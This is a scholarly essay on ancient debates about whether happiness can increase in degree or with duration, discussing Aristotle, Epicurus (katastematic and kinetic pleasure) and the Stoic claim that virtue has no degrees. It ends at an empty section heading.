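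In Book 9 Aristotle says that a good man will die for his friends or his country because he would choose one year of noble life over many ordinary years, and one great action over many small ones. The passage shows that a longer life is not always better, but it does not show that length counts for nothing. Aristotle's preference is compatible with measuring a life by the total value of its years, though he does not do this sum himself. If an ordinary year is worth 1 and the noble year is worth 50, the noble year is worth more than any ordinary life shorter than fifty years.

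The soldier who dies young is a problem for Aristotle's requirement that happiness occupy a complete life. He seems to give up his chance of happiness for a noble act, although Aristotle holds that everyone does everything for the sake of happiness. Perhaps he attains what happiness he can, since he would not live well even if he fled and lived longer.

A passage in Book 3 suggests more strongly that duration counts. Aristotle says that the more virtuous and the happier a brave man is, the more the thought of death will pain him, because he knows that he is losing the greatest goods. If living longer could not make a happy life better, a happy man of forty would have nothing to lose by dying. So Aristotle apparently thinks that further years of happiness are worth having. He also thinks that one man can be happier than another.

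### Pleasure as whole at each moment

Aristotle's account of pleasure can look like an argument that pleasure does not increase with duration. In Book 10, chapter 4, he compares pleasure with seeing. When a person looks at a tree, the seeing is complete at every moment and needs no later stage to finish it. Building a temple, by contrast, is incomplete until the end, because laying the foundations, fitting the stones together and cutting grooves in the columns all differ from one another and from the whole.

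Aristotle says that pleasure, like seeing, is whole at any moment, and that no pleasure needs to last longer to be complete in kind. He uses this against the theory in the *Philebus* that pleasure is a process and so exists for the sake of its result. If pleasure is already whole, it does not need a result to make it worthwhile.

Wolfsdorf shows that something can be complete at every moment without being as good as it can be at every moment. When Aristotle denies that pleasure is a process, "complete" means having no parts still to come. A few lines later he says that pleasure "completes" an activity, and Wolfsdorf argues that this means pleasure adds value to it. A person may see perfectly well and then see better because she enjoys what she is looking at. In chapter 5 Aristotle says that the pleasure proper to an activity increases it and makes it more exact and longer-lasting, so someone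 who loves geometry becomes better at it.

If Wolfsdorf is right, an activity can be whole at every moment and still improve. This would remove the argument that duration doesn't matter, since an hour of pleasure may be worth more than a minute even though both are equally whole. The point also applies to happiness, because happiness is an activity. Aristotle says in Book 1 that a virtuous life does not need pleasure as an added ornament, because people who love virtue already enjoy acting virtuously. A happy person therefore does not still need to acquire pleasure as a separate good. But she might come to enjoy her activity more and do it better as a result, which would be an increase in degree.

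Plato's followers argued that whatever admits of more and less is unlimited, and that pleasure therefore cannot be the good. Aristotle answers them in Book 10, chapter 3. People can be more or less just or brave, he says, but nobody concludes that justice and courage are unlimited. Health also has degrees and is still definite. It depends on a proportion between elements in the body, which can differ from one person to another and can loosen somewhat in the same person before that person loses their health.

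Aristotle compares pleasure to health, and the comparison also suggests how happiness might have both degrees and a limit. Two people can both be fully healthy even if one has better lungs. Yet health cannot increase forever, because there is a best condition for a human body. Aristotle does not apply the comparison directly to happiness, but it shows he accepted that a person can fully have a good and still have it to a greater degree.

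### Contemplation and the happiness of god

Aristotle comes closest to saying this about happiness in Book 10, chapter 8. He says there that happiness extends as far as contemplation does, and that those who contemplate more fully are happier, because contemplation is valuable in itself. Contemplation here means thinking about truths one already understands, not searching for them. The life of justice, courage and the other practical virtues is happy too, but only in a secondary way. External goods matter less to the philosopher than to the politician, and Lesley Brown notes that Aristotle says they can even hinder contemplation.

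Aristotle supports this ranking with an argument about the gods. Everyone thinks the gods are happy, but it would be ridiculous to imagine them signing contracts, facing dangers or giving away money. Contemplation is the only activity left for them, so the human activity most like theirs will be the happiest.

In Book 12 of the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle compares human happiness with god's. God's life is always like the best life that humans enjoy, which they enjoy only for a short time. Aristotle says it would be wonderful if god were always in the good state that we are sometimes in, and more wonderful if god were in a better one, as he thinks god is. So god's happiness is more continuous than ours and, it seems, better in quality. Aristotle therefore answers the question of comparison between beings more clearly than any of the others, since he thinks that some happy beings are happier than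 any human could be.

Human happiness differs from god's in kind as well as amount. In a passage of the *Eudemian Ethics* that Lesley Brown quotes, Aristotle rejects the argument that the happiest man will hardly need friends, since god has none. By the same reasoning, he says, a good man would think about nothing, since god is too good to think of anything besides himself. God is his own well-being, whereas human well-being depends on something else. A woman who gave up her friends to resemble god would therefore not become happier, because she would lack something that a happy human being needs.

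In the *Politics*, Aristotle argues from the case of god that each person is happy to the extent that he has virtue and practical wisdom and acts on them. God is happy because of what he is, not because of any external good. External goods are useful only up to a point, but goods of the soul become more useful the greater they are. Aristotle complains that most people think a little virtue is enough, yet try to increase their wealth and power without limit.

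Taken literally, this makes happiness proportional to virtue, so if virtue could increase forever, so could happiness. But Aristotle says only that a person cannot have *too much* virtue. In Book 2 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* he explains that there is no excess of courage or temperance, because these virtues consist in getting things exactly right. Virtue can therefore have an upper limit even though no one can have too much of it, just as a line can be perfectly straight but never too straight. Contemplation is a harder case, since a philosopher might always have more to understand, but fatigue, the need to eat and eventually death limit how much a human being can contemplate.

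### Can Aristotelian happiness be improved?

Heinaman returned to the subject in a 2002 paper on the improvability of *eudaimonia*, arguing that happiness as Aristotle conceives it can become better. The passages on great good luck and on contemplation support him, as does the remark that the brave man has more to lose because he is happier. These passages would make no sense if happiness already contained every good, as the strictest inclusive reading holds.

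One reply is that happiness has a threshold. A life is happy once it contains enough virtuous activity, with enough external goods to sustain it, for long enough. Lives above the threshold may differ, but all of them are happy. This explains why Aristotle can treat happiness as something people either have or lack, and why small misfortunes do not destroy it. It also explains why a happy man who suffers misfortunes like Priam's can lose his happiness without becoming wretched, since the threshold of misery is lower than the threshold of happiness.

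But the reply concedes most of what Heinaman claims. If one happy life can be better than another, then something can improve a happy life, even if it does not make it any more true that the life is happy. The reply does not fit Aristotle's words either. He says that people who contemplate more fully are *happier*, not merely that their lives are better. He also holds that no addition could improve the highest good, whereas something that meets a threshold can still be improved.

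Aristotle can keep this stronger claim if it concerns only additions from outside. A gift of money does not itself add to a person's happiness, but it may enable them to act better, and to act better is to be happier. On this interpretation, he denies that happiness increases *by addition* but allows it to increase in degree and probably with duration. The interpretation requires some charity, because honour and pleasure are good in themselves and he never quite explains why they do not count as additions. His later followers, the Peripatetics, had to defend his position against Stoics who thought he had allowed happiness to depend on luck.

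So Aristotle only partly agrees with those who deny that happiness can increase. He sets a limit on wealth and luck, because they are useful only for living well and a person can have more of them than she can use. The only limit he sets on virtuous activity is what human beings are capable of, and he thinks a god is capable of more.

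## Epicurus: the removal of pain as the limit of pleasure

Epicurus thought that happiness is pleasure, and he agreed with Plato that a happy person needs nothing more. To hold both views, he had to reject Philebus' claim that pleasure has no limit. He does this in the third of the forty maxims in his *Principal Doctrines*: "The magnitude of pleasure reaches its limit in the removal of all pain." In the eighteenth he adds that once the pain of want has gone, bodily pleasure can vary but not increase.

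Nikolsky (2001) suggests in *Epicurus On Pleasure* that Epicurus made the removal of pain the limit of pleasure to answer a Platonist argument that used the image of leaking jars. Plato's followers argued that if pleasure lies in satisfying desires, and satisfaction leaves us in a neutral state, then a hedonist should keep stirring up desires and never quite satisfy them, like someone refilling jars that leak. But if the satisfied state is the greatest pleasure, a hedonist has good reason to satisfy desires fully and not stir up more.

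Most of what Epicurus wrote has not survived. The fullest version of his argument comes from the Roman statesman Cicero, who has an Epicurean named Torquatus present it in the dialogue *On Ends* (45 BC). Cicero, as a character in the dialogue, attacks the argument in Book II.

### From no pain to the greatest pleasure

Taken together with the maxims and with Epicurus' *Letter to Menoeceus*, Torquatus' speech gives this argument:

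1. Anyone who is aware of their own condition feels either pleasure or pain.
2. So anyone who is aware and feels no pain feels pleasure.
3. Pleasure increases only as pain decreases.
4. Someone who feels no pain has none left to lose.
5. So that person's pleasure cannot increase, although it can vary.

Torquatus defends the claim that there is no neutral state between pleasure and pain by describing relief. When a pain leaves us, he says, we rejoice in being free of it, and whatever we rejoice in is a pleasure. This is true of relief, but relief fades. A man whose toothache stops on Monday may be delighted all evening but no longer be thinking about his teeth by Thursday. Torquatus has to show that on Thursday the man still enjoys being free of the pain.

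James Warren looks for an answer in a short note, *Cicero De Finibus 1.37–8* (2009). Torquatus says that anyone who perceives how he is affected must be in pleasure or in pain. He may only be repeating that there is no middle state, or he may mean that we perceive our bodies either as lacking something or as not lacking anything, and feel lack as pain and its absence as pleasure. Since a body either lacks something or does not, no third feeling is possible. Warren points out that the Epicureans would then need to say that we always perceive our own condition, which Torquatus does not say. The man who has forgotten his teeth seems to be a counterexample.

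Even if there is no neutral state between pleasure and pain, pleasure may have no limit. If every room were either warm or cold, a room that was not cold would be warm, but it might still be able to get warmer. To get a limit, Epicurus also needs the claim that pleasure increases only as pain decreases. Pleasure would then be like darkness, which increases only as light decreases and cannot increase once no light is left. Most people think pleasure is more like warmth and can keep increasing after the pain has gone.

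In the *Letter to Menoeceus*, Epicurus argues for his view from the needs of living things. Everything we do, he says, is for the sake of being without pain and fear. Once we achieve this, the storm in the soul is over, because a living thing then has nothing more to look for. We need pleasure only when its absence hurts us, so once we are free of pain we no longer need it.

*Epicurus on Pleasure, a Complete Life, and Death* (Voorhoeve 2018) quotes Cicero's complaint that this makes pleasure a strange goal, since we apparently have no use for it as long as nothing hurts. But a person without pain needs no *further* pleasure only because she already has it, just as a woman who has just eaten needs no food only because she has had enough.

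Torquatus gives the same answer to Chrysippus, the third head of the Stoic school. A statue in Athens showed Chrysippus holding out one hand, in memory of an argument he was fond of. He argued that your hand, as it is now, wants nothing, but that it would want pleasure if pleasure were a good, so pleasure is not a good. Torquatus thinks this refutes anyone who believes that all pleasure is a tickling of the senses, but it does not refute Epicurus, because on his view a hand that feels no pain already has the pleasure that Chrysippus says it would want.

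These arguments show at most that someone without pain does not *need* more pleasure. Plato left unsettled in the *Philebus* whether more would still be *better*. Epicurus seems to settle this by assuming that pleasure is good only insofar as it meets a need, so a pleasure that meets no need cannot make anyone better off. A critic can accept everything Epicurus says about hunger and thirst and still reject this assumption.

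### Water, wine and two kinds of pleasure

Cicero asks Torquatus whether a thirsty man enjoys drinking. Torquatus says that of course he does, but that this pleasure differs from that of having quenched one's thirst. Drinking is a kinetic pleasure, one that consists in movement or change. Having no thirst is a katastematic pleasure (from *katastema*, a settled condition). In *On Choices*, a lost work quoted by Diogenes Laertius, Epicurus classes peace of mind (*ataraxia*) and freedom from bodily pain (*aponia*) as katastematic, and joy and delight as kinetic.

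Rosenbaum (1990) argues in *Epicurus on Pleasure and the Complete Life* that the limit concerns katastematic pleasure. Kinetic pleasures such as joy and delight seem able to grow more intense indefinitely, so a person whose goal was kinetic pleasure would always have a reason to seek more.

Suppose a woman comes in from the fields and nothing troubles her except thirst. A jug of water will remove her thirst completely, and so will a jug of wine and water. On Epicurus' view she ends with the same amount of pleasure either way, because once her thirst is gone the wine has no more pain to remove. The wine tastes different, and this is what he means by variation. He makes the same point about food in the letter, where he says that plain food brings as much pleasure as an expensive diet once the pain of want has gone, and that bread and water give the highest pleasure to a hungry person.

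Epicurus allows luxuries such as wine, but he worries that a person might come to need them, because she would then suffer whenever she could not get them. He says that the people who enjoy luxury most are those who need it least, and that a simple diet puts us in better condition for an occasional feast.

But if some people enjoy a feast more than others, enjoyment seems to have degrees even among people who are not hungry. Wolfsdorf (2009), in *Epicurus on Εὐφροσύνη and Ἐνέργεια*, suggests that some pleasures of the senses may feel more intense than others, as long as they stay within the boundary of freedom from pain. The limit would then apply to how much good pleasure does us, not to how strongly we feel it.

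Cicero says he cannot understand what Epicurus means by variation in pleasure. He understands how colours, poems or fortunes can vary, and he accepts that different things give different pleasures, but he does not see how wine can agreeably stimulate the senses of someone already free from pain without increasing that person's pleasure. This raises a dilemma for Epicurus. Either the taste of the wine makes the drinker better off, in which case freedom from pain was not the limit of pleasure, or it does not, and the drinker has no reason to want it.

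Epicurus could reply that we often choose between things without thinking that one is greater. A walker on a flat-topped mountain may cross from the north side to the south for a different view, even though it is no higher. He could add that monotony causes boredom, which is a kind of distress, so variety often removes a pain.

This explains much, but not all, of our liking for variety. Suppose the woman is not bored with water and would not mind at all having no wine, but would gladly walk to the next room to fetch some. Epicurus has to say that she is no better off for drinking it. His position is consistent, but it will persuade only people who already agree that only need gives pleasure its value.

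In Doctrine 9 Epicurus hints at why pleasures differ. He says that if every pleasure could accumulate until it lasted and filled the whole body, or at least its main parts, no pleasure would ever differ from another. The taste of wine occupies the tongue for a moment, whereas freedom from pain can extend through the whole person and last for years. This may be why he ranks freedom from pain above any single treat, but it does not explain why having both is no better than freedom from pain alone.

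### What the thirsty drinker enjoys

Scholars disagree about what the woman enjoys while she is still thirsty and drinking. Cyril Bailey, Anthony Long, David Sedley and Warren hold that kinetic pleasure can come from the process of removing a pain. Carlo Diano, John Rist and others hold that it occurs only where pain is already absent.

Diano relies partly on the rest of Doctrine 3, where Epicurus says that wherever there is pleasure, there is no pain for as long as the pleasure lasts. Since the woman is still thirsty, her pleasure must be in a part of her that does not hurt, her palate. Lucretius, a Roman poet of the first century BC who put Epicurus' philosophy into verse, says that the pleasure of taste belongs to the palate and stops once the food has gone down the throat. In Doctrine 4 Epicurus also says that during a long illness the body can feel more pleasure than pain, which makes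 sense if one part of the body can feel pleasure while another feels pain.

Wolfsdorf agrees with Diano, although he admits that the Latin in Cicero's example more naturally refers to the process of quenching thirst. Nikolsky objects that almost no ancient writer mentions one pleasure for the palate and another for the stomach.

The dispute concerns only how people reach the limit. On Diano's view, more and more parts of the woman's body become free from pain until her whole body is, while Long and Sedley hold that she also enjoys the change itself. On both views, her pleasure stops increasing once her thirst has gone.

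### A sleeper's pleasure

The Cyrenaics held that pleasure and pain are both movements. Freedom from pain is not a movement, so they concluded that it is not a pleasure. Diogenes Laertius reports that they compared it to being asleep. According to another ancient report, which Voorhoeve cites, they called it the condition of a dead man. Callicles had made the same objection when he said that a man whose jars are full lives like a stone.

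The comparison with a dead man fails because Epicurus holds that all good and evil require sensation, which the dead lack. The sleeper is not a counterexample either, since Torquatus speaks only of people who are aware of their condition. The Epicurean wise man is active, since he eats, teaches and talks with his friends. Rosenbaum quotes Annas's description of katastematic pleasure as "the pleasure of normal untrammelled activity". A man with healthy knees feels something like this when he goes for a walk.

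Cicero has a better objection, because his examples are people who are awake. He distinguishes three states, pleasure, pain and the absence of both, and says that he himself is in the third as he speaks. He then asks whether a host who is not thirsty gets the same pleasure from mixing a drink as his thirsty guest gets from drinking it. Torquatus loses patience and complains that Cicero is quibbling.

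Torquatus could have answered that the host has the greater pleasure, since he already has what the guest is drinking to obtain. People in severe pain often envy anyone who is merely walking down the street. But their envy shows only that feeling no pain is better than feeling pain, which Cicero does not deny. Hieronymus of Rhodes, whom Cicero mentions, even made freedom from pain the final aim while denying that it was a pleasure. Torquatus has to show that the host's pleasure could not be greater.

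The replies to the Cyrenaics and to Cicero are hard to combine. If katastematic pleasure is simply the absence of pain, it has an obvious maximum, but then Cicero's bored host is already as happy as he can be, as long as his boredom does not distress him. If it is the enjoyment of healthy activity, it is easy to see why it is pleasant, but it no longer has an obvious maximum. One conversation can be more absorbing than another even if no one in either conversation is in pain. An Epicurean who makes freedom from pain attractive in this way therefore needs a separate argument that it cannot increase.

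### Whether the distinction is Epicurus' own

Justin Gosling and Christopher Taylor argued in 1982 that the distinction between katastematic and kinetic pleasure was not important to Epicurus. They rely partly on a passage from his lost book *On the End*, where he says he cannot conceive of the good without the pleasures of taste, sex, hearing and beautiful shapes. If freedom from pain were the greatest good and a separate kind of pleasure, he should have been able to conceive of the good without these other pleasures. Gosling and Taylor also doubt that people perceive bare freedom from pain, although Epicurus makes perception the test of what is good.

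Nikolsky goes further and argues that Epicurus never divided pleasure into two kinds. Cicero, Diogenes Laertius and the later author Athenaeus report the division, but Nikolsky does not find it in Epicurus' longer surviving texts, in Lucretius or in Plutarch, a Platonist who wrote against the Epicureans. He traces it to a scheme that later members of the Academy used to classify ethical theories. On his view, "movement" and "absence of pain" describe the same pleasure. For example, a person who is not cold is warm, and the warmth is a pleasant sensation.

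The main evidence against Nikolsky is the passage from *On Choices*, in which Epicurus calls peace of mind and freedom from pain katastematic pleasures and contrasts them with joy and delight. Nikolsky replies that joy and delight both belong to the soul. He takes Epicurus to mean that every pleasure has two sides, a painless condition and the soul's active response to it.

Wolfsdorf answers that the word for delight, *euphrosyne*, need not mean a pleasure of the soul. Greek poets connected it with feasts and dancing, and a later Epicurean used it for a sexual pleasure. So Epicurus may be giving one mental and one bodily example of each kind of pleasure. Wolfsdorf explains the passage from *On the End* by arguing that the pleasures of the senses reveal the healthy condition on which they depend, as enjoying a beautiful shape reveals that one's eyes are working well.

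The evidence supports Wolfsdorf's view. Besides the passage from *On Choices*, Diogenes Laertius quotes Metrodorus, Epicurus' close associate, who says that people conceive of pleasure both as movement and as a state of rest. But this evidence does not show that the two feel different. *Pleasure and Human Good in Epicurus* proposes that Epicurus had a single conception of pleasure and distinguished only the conditions in which people feel it. In her dissertation *Pleasure and the Absence of Pain*, Kelly Arenson counts even the pleasure of taste as katastematic when it involves no pain. If she is right, the highest pleasure is much less austere than Cicero supposed.

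Epicurus states the limit in Doctrines 3 and 18 without mentioning two kinds of pleasure, so it does not depend on how this dispute is resolved. But the limit is harder to accept if Nikolsky is right. He infers that any smell that isn't unpleasant must please us as much as the most delicate perfume. Someone who distinguishes the two kinds can admit that the perfume smells better and deny only that it improves on freedom from pain.

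### The limit for the mind

A healthy man who has just eaten may still be terrified of punishment after death. His body has reached its limit of pleasure, but he is not happy. In the second half of Doctrine 18, Epicurus therefore sets a separate limit for the mind, which people reach by reasoning about the things that used to cause their greatest fears.

According to Diogenes Laertius, Epicurus thought mental pain worse than bodily pain because the flesh suffers only from what is happening now, while the mind also suffers over the past and the future. Food relieves hunger, but relieving mental pain requires understanding that the gods do not interfere with us and that death is the end of sensation. In Doctrine 11, Epicurus says that people would have no need of natural science if they had never feared the sky or death and had understood the limits of pain and desire.

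Desires can also cause anxiety. The *Letter to Menoeceus* divides them into groundless and natural desires, and counts some of the natural ones as necessary for happiness, comfort or life. Voorhoeve explains the division as a way to become less vulnerable. A woman who wants only food, shelter, friends and an accurate view of the world has less to lose than one who also wants to be famous. She can still enjoy fine clothes if she sees them as one of several ways to dress.

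Nobody can be completely safe, however. Metrodorus described happiness as sound health together with confidence that it will continue, and Cicero asks who can be confident of his health even until this evening. Voorhoeve replies that peace of mind does not require certainty. A reasonable person does not worry about a 5 per cent chance of a mild headache tomorrow, although she would worry about a 5 per cent chance of kidney stones. She can ignore any possible harm if it is unlikely enough, so she can be wholly free from anxiety even though some danger remains.

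This is a good answer for people who have been fairly lucky, but it is less helpful to someone like Cicero's friend Gnaeus Octavius, who had long and repeated attacks of pain in which all his joints felt as if they were on fire. Epicurus taught that severe pain is short and long pain is mild, but Octavius' pain was neither short nor mild, and he had good reason to expect another attack. Reaching the mind's limit of pleasure therefore depends more on fortune than Epicurus admits when he says that fortune seldom interferes with the wise.

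### Why more time adds nothing

In Doctrine 19 Epicurus claims that "unlimited time and limited time afford an equal amount of pleasure" if we use reason to measure the limits of pleasure. He explains why in Doctrine 20. The body treats pleasure as unlimited and would need unlimited time to provide it. But the mind understands where the body's pleasure ends and has removed its fears about the future, so it makes life complete and no longer needs unlimited time. Aristotle thought a complete life had to be fairly long, but for Epicurus a life becomes complete when a person reaches the limit of pleasure.

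The *Letter to Menoeceus* compares time with food. Just as people choose the most pleasant food and not simply the largest portion, Epicurus says, a wise man wants the most pleasant time and not merely the longest. This shows that a short good life can be better than a long bad one. The comparison has to go further to support Doctrine 19, and perhaps it can, since a larger portion of the same dish is no better for someone who has already had enough.

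Rosenbaum defends the doctrine by comparing katastematic pleasure to complete health. Someone who has been completely healthy for forty years is no healthier than someone who made a complete recovery last week. Similarly, a person either has some pain or has none, and someone who has had none for years is no more free of pain than someone whose pain has just ended. Rosenbaum concludes that a person who has reached the highest good cannot have more of it by living longer. She may still want a longer life for other reasons, such as a greater variety of pleasures.

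The comparison shows that time does not increase the degree of pleasure, just as Aristotle had said that it does not increase whiteness. But nearly everyone would choose forty years of complete health over one. Rosenbaum accepts that a longer life can contain more pleasant moments, and takes Doctrine 19 to concern only how much time a person needs to have the highest good. Read this way, the doctrine is easier to believe, but it does not show that a happy person loses nothing by dying early.

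Voorhoeve tries to show this too. He accepts that death is bad for people if living longer would have made their lives better as a whole, but argues that a wise Epicurean's life is already complete, so more time would not improve it. Whether a life is complete depends partly on what the person wants. A man who longs to see his daughter grow up needs to live until she has, and in the ancient world he could not count on doing so. Demographers estimate that fewer than half of people then reached twenty, and that a twenty-year-old had an 8 per cent chance of dying within five years. An Epicurean therefore avoids strong desires that only a long future could satisfy. Epicurus says in a surviving fragment, "He who has least need of tomorrow will most gladly greet tomorrow."

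This is sensible advice about fear, but people can benefit from things they do not want. A child who has never heard of the sea does not long for it, but she may still love her first day at the beach. An Epicurean would answer that the child does not know what she is missing, whereas a wise man knows that more time would only bring him more of what he already has.

Lucretius makes this point in Book 3 of *On the Nature of Things*, where he imagines Nature scolding a man who complains that he must die. If his life has pleased him, and its good things have not run out as if through a cracked jar, he should leave like a guest who has eaten his fill. If his life has not pleased him, he has no reason to want more of it. Nature has nothing new to offer him even if he lives forever, because everything is always the same. Lucretius later adds that living longer creates no new pleasure.

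But a guest who has eaten his fill at noon will be hungry by evening and glad of his supper. Lucretius can reply that supper will only bring him back to the level of pleasure he had at noon. This is true, but it leaves open whether that pleasure is worth having again.

In a passage that Voorhoeve quotes, the modern philosopher Bernard Williams compares someone who dies before gaining life's rewards with someone who enjoys them into old age. He argues that if the rewards are valuable, more of them is better than less. Epicurus can agree that the person who died early missed something, because she never reached the limit of pleasure. A better test would compare two people who both reached it at thirty, one of whom died the next day while the other lived to seventy. Most people will still side with Williams, but Epicurus denies that more is better once the limit has been reached.

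Cicero argues that a hedonist cannot consistently deny that happiness increases with time. He allows that someone who finds happiness in virtue, as the Stoics do, can consistently deny it. But if pain is worse the longer it lasts, he says, pleasure must be better the longer it lasts.

Rosenbaum replies that pleasure and pain need not work in the same way. Thirst grows stronger over time, whereas freedom from thirst has no strength that could grow. But his example does not quite answer Cicero's point, because a thirst that grows stronger is increasing in degree. Even a headache of constant strength is worse if it lasts a week rather than an hour.

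Epicurus can give a better reply by appealing again to need. Throughout the week, the man with the headache needs it to stop, so every hour adds to the time he spends with an unmet need. A man without pain has no unmet need at any hour, and if he dies he will not have one afterwards. This explains why pain can add up over time even though freedom from pain does not, so Epicurus can hold both views without inconsistency.

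But it also leaves a happy person with little reason to stay alive. Epicurus says that a wise man does not reject life, and in Doctrine 20 that the mind does not shun pleasure even though it does not need unlimited time. Suppose that such a man has a painless but fatal disease that a spoonful of slightly unpleasant medicine would cure. If further years of happiness would add nothing to his life, it is hard to see why he should take the medicine.

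### Rivalling Zeus

Cicero thinks that Epicurus' doctrine about time has an absurd result. Epicurus' wise man and the gods both have the greatest pleasure, so if living forever adds nothing, Jupiter is no happier than Epicurus.

Epicurus said that a person who is not hungry, thirsty or cold, and who expects to stay that way, could rival even Zeus in happiness. At the end of the *Letter to Menoeceus* he promises that a student who practises its teachings will live "as a god among men".

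This seems to conflict with the distinction Diogenes Laertius reports between the highest happiness, which cannot grow, and a second sort, which can. If humans can have only the second sort, no human can rival Zeus.

But Diogenes does not say that humans can have only the second sort. He gives the gods as an example of the highest happiness, and a human being without pain or fear might have it too. The second sort would then belong to people who still have some pain but whose pleasures outweigh it, and it would increase when a pain goes away or a new joy arrives. Torquatus says that the wise man's pleasures always outweigh his pains, which suggests that even a wise man has some pains.

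On the day he died, Epicurus seems to have had the sort of happiness that admits addition and subtraction. He wrote to his friend Hermarchus that diseases of the bladder and intestines were causing him the most severe pain, but that the joy of remembering his philosophical discoveries counterbalanced it, and he called the day a happy one. Cicero says that this contradicts the view that pain is the greatest evil. Epicurus was certainly not at the limit of bodily pleasure that day, but pleasures that counterbalanced his pains could still give him this lesser sort of happiness.

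Alternatively, the additions and subtractions may be only variations, such as the taste of wine, which would fit the plural "pleasures". But variation does not increase happiness either, so it would be odd to contrast it with a happiness that cannot grow.

If a human can have the highest happiness, then gods can be no happier than humans, only more securely happy. A god is never in pain, whereas a person who is perfectly content tonight may wake up with a kidney stone. Cicero anticipates this reply and rejects it, because Epicurus also claimed that the wise man would find it delightful to burn to death. Cicero's objection is a good reason to doubt the claim about burning, but it is still true that humans can suffer and gods can't.

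Epicurus disagrees with Aristotle, who thought that a god is happier than any human. For Epicurus, a god may live longer and have greater powers, but cannot have less pain than a human who has none.

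## The Stoics: a good without degrees

Epicurus argued that pleasure has a limit, so a happy human is as happy as a god. The Stoics reached the same conclusion without making pleasure part of happiness. They held that virtue is the only good, and that happiness is a life of virtue in agreement with nature. They argued that since virtue has no degrees, a virtuous person cannot become happier by staying healthy, growing rich or living longer. They called this person the sage, and thought that nobody else is happy at all.

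Almost all of the early Stoics' books are lost. The fullest account of their case is in Book III of Cicero's *On Ends*, where the senator Marcus Cato explains the system to Cicero, who attacks it in the next book. Brunner (2010), in *Totas paginas commovere?*, warns that Cicero's point of view may have distorted the Stoics' theory. This matters more for Cato's reasons than for his conclusions, since Diogenes Laertius and Plutarch also report that the Stoics denied degrees of goodness and of happiness.

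### Cato's argument

Cato begins with newborn babies. He says they reach for what keeps them healthy before they have felt any pleasure or pain, so they care first about themselves, not pleasure. As a child grows up, she selects healthy and useful things more regularly and with more understanding. Eventually she notices the order and harmony in her own conduct and comes to value this harmony far more than anything she used to reach for. Cato compares her to someone who cares more for a new friend than for the person who introduced them. She understands what is good only at this last stage.

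The rest of his case, which he spreads over several chapters, comes to this:

1. The good is what is complete by nature.
2. It differs in kind from everything else that has value, so no amount of other valuable things adds up to a good.
3. Virtue is the only good.
4. Happiness consists in having the good.
5. So no amount of health or wealth makes a happy person happier.
6. The good lies in harmony with nature, and harmony cannot increase.
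7. So even more true goods, or more time, would not make a happy person happier.

Cato takes the first step from Diogenes of Babylon, who led the Stoic school in the second century BC. "Complete" here is closer to Aristotle's sense in which a flute-player is complete if he lacks nothing in skill, and it means more than his other sense, "chosen only for its own sake". A thing that is complete in this way cannot get any better, so the Stoics build a limit into their definition of the good, though they still have to show that something fits it.

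Cato supports the second step only with a comparison. Honey is very sweet, but we recognise its sweetness by its own flavour, not by comparing it with other foods. Likewise, the good is supremely valuable because of the kind of thing it is. The comparison explains why other things cannot add to the good, since no amount of salt will make a dish taste of honey. But a second spoonful of honey will make the dish sweeter, so a difference in kind does not show that there cannot be more of the good itself, and the Stoics need the sixth step to establish this.

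### Why virtue is the only good

Cato's main argument for the third step is that whatever is good is praiseworthy, and whatever is praiseworthy is honourable, so whatever is good is honourable. He defends the first premise by arguing that a good thing is desirable, therefore pleasing, therefore worthy of approval, and therefore praiseworthy. This chain is weak, because a hot bath is desirable and pleasing, but nobody deserves praise for having one.

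Chrysippus used a similar chain of argument, but his own remarks pose a problem for it. Plutarch, in *De Stoicorum repugnantiis*, a collection of Stoic self-contradictions, quotes him as saying that it would be silly to praise a man for enduring a fly's bite, even though he endures it virtuously. Scholars dispute the exact wording of one of the fragments, but Keimpe Algra also takes it to concern virtuous acts that do not automatically deserve praise. If some good acts are not praiseworthy, Cato's first premise is false.

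Diogenes Laertius reports a Stoic argument that wealth and health are not goods. Just as heat warms and does not cool, a good thing benefits and does not harm. But people can use wealth and health both well and badly, so neither is a good. A healthy tyrant, for example, does more harm than a bedridden one.

An opponent may reply that health is at least good for people who use it well. The Stoics would say that these people benefit from the good use, which is virtue. But this does not settle whether a wise woman who would use her health well gains anything more by having it. According to Diogenes Laertius, even the prominent Stoic Posidonius counted health and wealth among the goods.

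Cato has another reason for wanting virtue to be the only good. If pain is an evil, he says, a wise man under torture cannot be happy, and nobody can be truly brave, since a brave man despises pain and no one can despise what he believes to be evil. This explains what the Stoics would lose by giving up their view, but it does not show that the view is true, because happiness may be less secure than they hoped.

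### Lamps, honey and shoes

The Stoics' view of health lets them avoid Aristotle's difficulty about adding a small good to happiness. Cato admits that wisdom and health together would be more desirable than wisdom alone if health were desirable in the same sense as wisdom. But the Stoics deny that it is. They say health has value without being a good, and that its value does not add to the value of wisdom.

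Cato then illustrates that bodily advantages matter little beside virtue. They are like the light of a lamp in sunlight, a drop of honey in the Aegean, a sixpence to the rich king Croesus, or a single step on the way to India.

These images do not fit the theory. A lamp and the sun both give light, and a step towards India is a tiny part of the journey. Suppose virtue is worth a million units of happiness and health is worth one. Together they are worth 1,000,001, and a million such advantages would be worth as much as virtue. Cato needs the total to stay at a million however many advantages he adds. So the images would support only the claim that health adds very little to happiness. To argue that it adds nothing, he has to rely on the difference in kind.

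Cato also holds that more of what is truly good would not make a life happier, and he argues for this by comparing the good to opportuneness, the quality of coming at the right time. A well-timed warning does not become better timed by going on longer, because it already has its proper measure. He thinks the good is like this because it consists in harmony with nature.

The Stoics made the same point with shoes. If a shoe's only merit were fitting the foot, many shoes would be no better than few, and big ones no better than small ones. Unlike the lamp, the shoe works as an argument by analogy. It shows that a thing can fully have some good qualities that neither size nor number increases.

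But a woman with two pairs of well-fitting shoes has an advantage over a woman with one, though neither pair fits any better. Cato excludes this advantage only by assuming that fit is the whole merit of a shoe. Someone who thinks a life can contain more or less good will not accept the corresponding assumption about happiness.

Cato considers the objection that if health is worth more when it lasts, wisdom must be too. He replies that we measure health by how long it lasts but virtue by its timeliness, and that by the objector's reasoning an easy childbirth would be better if it took longer. His reply shows that not everything good is better for lasting. But we want childbirth to be short because, unlike wisdom, it is something we want to end.

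His account of wise action gives a better reason. He says that wisdom is more like dancing than navigation. A navigator succeeds only when the ship arrives, whereas a dancer's goal is the dancing itself. A wise action is likewise right from the moment it begins, whatever its result, so a sage who dies halfway through a good deed has not failed. But this does not show that one right action cannot be better than another. Aristotle also thought that some activities are complete at every moment, yet he allowed that a person can do them better or worse. To rule this out, the Stoics need the claim that virtue has no degrees.

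### Straight sticks

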